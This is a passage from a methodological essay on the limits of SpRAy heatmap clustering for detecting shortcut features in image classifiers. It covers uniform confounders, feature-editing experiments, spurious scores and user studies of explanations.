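Two controls would help in a new analysis: computing the heatmaps again from the score of an unrelated class, and computing them with a network of the same design but random weights. If the same clusters appear, the images probably explain them better than the model does. Even random weights should produce some overlap, for the reasons Binder and colleagues give.

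### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only where the relevance lies, so similar heatmaps can accompany different behaviour. Atrey and colleagues point out that many concepts can occupy the same pixels. In their experiments with the maze game Amidar, a trained agent's heatmaps kept highlighting the displayed score. The researchers altered that display in four ways, for instance by freezing it or resetting it to zero from time to time. The agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the relevance on the score followed much the same course each time.

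SpRAy can merge two strategies into one cluster, as it might with reliance on iron and reliance on the shape of the ventricles in the brain scans. It can also split one strategy between clusters, as it did with the source tag in portrait and landscape photographs. The number of clusters can therefore be higher or lower than the number of strategies. Clustering relevance by hidden channel reduces both errors, provided the channels separate the features in question.

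### A shortcut used on every image

SpRAy finds a strategy by contrasting it with other strategies in the same set. If a hospital stamps every scan of one disease and the network relies on the stamp each time, the heatmaps form one dense cluster with no eigengap to reveal the stamp, just as they would if the network used a single sound strategy.

The problem arises even when a few scans lack the stamp, because the minimum group size of *k* + 1 applies to those scans too. In a class of 300 with *k* = 6, a confounder must be present in at least seven images and absent from at least seven, so its share must be between about 2.3 and 97.7 percent. If 295 of the 300 scans have the stamp, the five without it will be linked to stamped scans.

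The simplest of three partial remedies is to look at heatmaps from the main cluster, even when nothing marks it as suspicious. Relevance on a stamp in the corner is easy to see, and because all the heatmaps share it, checking a handful is enough. But this works only for features a person can see in a heatmap. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also planted a blurred background, and the attribution methods did not reliably reveal it, even to researchers who knew what to look for.

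If the average heatmap for one disease peaks in a corner of the image while those for other diseases peak in the lungs, the first is worth a closer look. An unusually tight cluster is another reason to look closer, though scans of a single organ in a fixed position will also produce one.

The third remedy is to cluster several classes together, with every heatmap computed from the same output. Suppose all 300 disease scans and 20 of 300 healthy scans carry the stamp. If the heatmaps are computed from the "disease" score, the 20 healthy scans should have positive relevance on the stamp and cluster with the disease scans, where their "healthy" labels stand out. If no healthy scan has a stamp, the clusters match the diagnoses, as they would if the network had learned real signs of disease.

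In that last case, no image in the data can distinguish the two explanations, so someone has to make one. Delzer and Bender face the same problem when correcting models. Of the methods they compare, only counterfactual knowledge distillation can work when the confounder and the class coincide perfectly, because it generates the missing combinations.

### Deciding whether a strategy is valid

Clusters can't show whether a strategy is acceptable. Anders and colleagues write that the line between a Clever Hans feature and a harmless one often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge. Within one model, a feature can even be acceptable for one class and not for another. Water, for example, is very good evidence for a lake but poor evidence for a boat. Delzer and Bender raise this as a problem for correction methods that suppress a feature everywhere, since removing a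 confounder for one class may damage a valid strategy for another.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people without subject expertise can still use explanations to detect erratic behaviour. That seems right, but interpreting the behaviour may take an expert. A programmer may notice that the relevance in some X-rays lies on a metal clip, but it takes a radiologist to know whether surgeons place such clips only after a diagnosis.

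### Changing the feature

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists causal misreading among the typical failures of attribution, since the methods give no causal answer. The fourth premise therefore needs an experiment, as in the edits to the source tag and the padding in 2019. The analyst can remove the feature, add it or replace it:

| Change | What an effect supports | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
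| Remove it from images in the cluster | These decisions depended on it | Another cue takes over, or the gap itself affects the model |
| Add it to images without it | It can push the model towards the class | The addition covers something or looks unnatural |
| Replace it with a different version | Its content matters, not just the presence of something there | The replacement is a cue for another class |

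One kind of edit may not be enough to show whether a classifier uses a feature. Suppose a classifier's horse score is the larger of two numbers, one for a tag and one for a horse. If both are 5 for an image, removing the tag leaves the score unchanged, which seems to show that the classifier doesn't use the tag. But adding the tag to a picture of an empty meadow raises the score from 0 to 5.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues measure the effect of the second kind of edit with a *spurious score*. They take images that lack the feature and that the model doesn't assign to the suspect class, then add the feature. The score is the fraction of images that switch to that class, so if 170 of 200 switch, it is 0.85. They call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 and normal if it is below 0.1. A useful control is to add a different mark of the same size in the same place.

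The analyst can test the cluster as well as the feature by comparing images inside and outside the cluster. If the cluster represents reliance on wooden hurdles, painting out the hurdles should lower the score more for its members than for other photographs with hurdles. If the score drops equally in both groups, the model uses hurdles, but the cluster has not picked out the images where they matter.

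The edit should also leave a plausible picture. In the lighting example, blanking one patch changed the output, but dimming the whole room would not. Atrey and colleagues distinguish edits that only distort pixels from edits that change the scene while preserving the concept under test, such as moving a tunnel in Breakout. They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which alter other relevant things along with the intended one, as cropping the aeroplane photographs did.

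Counterfactual explainers search for a small, realistic change to an image that flips the classifier's decision, without anyone having to name a feature. In Delzer and Bender's example, one change flipped the decision from "not smiling" to "smiling" by altering the mouth, and another did so by making the watermark bolder. Because this approach alters the image, it can expose a shortcut present in every image of a class. The search can also produce an adversarial example, a nearly invisible perturbation that flips the decision without explaining it.

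### Proposing hypotheses or certifying models

A successful intervention makes the first three premises much less important. If adding a tag to a picture of a car makes the classifier label it a horse, the tag affects the classifier's output, whether or not LRP is faithful and whatever value of *k* was used. The heatmaps and clusters were then used to suggest what to test, which an imperfect method can do.

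The main defence of SpRAy is that it is an exploratory tool whose findings still need to be checked. In the 2019 procedure, the clusters go "to the user for inspection", and Lapuschkin and colleagues call such analysis a first step towards confirming that a system is trustworthy. Anders and colleagues use SpRAy only to identify a suspected artefact, then test the network's sensitivity to it in a later step. Atrey and colleagues, though critical of heatmaps, also accept them for exploration. This defence does not cover every claim made for SpRAy, since the 2019 abstract also presents it as a way of "validating" a model's behaviour.

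Editing can't help when SpRAy finds no suspicious cluster, because the analyst has nothing to edit. Any reassurance then depends entirely on the first three premises. The network may have used a shortcut on every image, or the heatmaps may have missed the shortcut.

The defence also depends on people following up the leads. Atrey and colleagues surveyed research on game-playing agents and found 46 claims based on heatmaps, only three of which had further experimental support. People may also fail to recognise the leads. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw heatmaps did not clearly reject the faulty models, whether or not they had been warned about possible artefacts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of whether some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts.

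Those participants didn't have SpRAy, which groups the affected images together and so makes a shared tag easier to notice. The aeroplane borders show that SpRAy can produce a correct lead that experts had missed, but not how often its leads are correct. Researchers could measure that by reporting every suspicious cluster they tested, including those where the edit made no difference.
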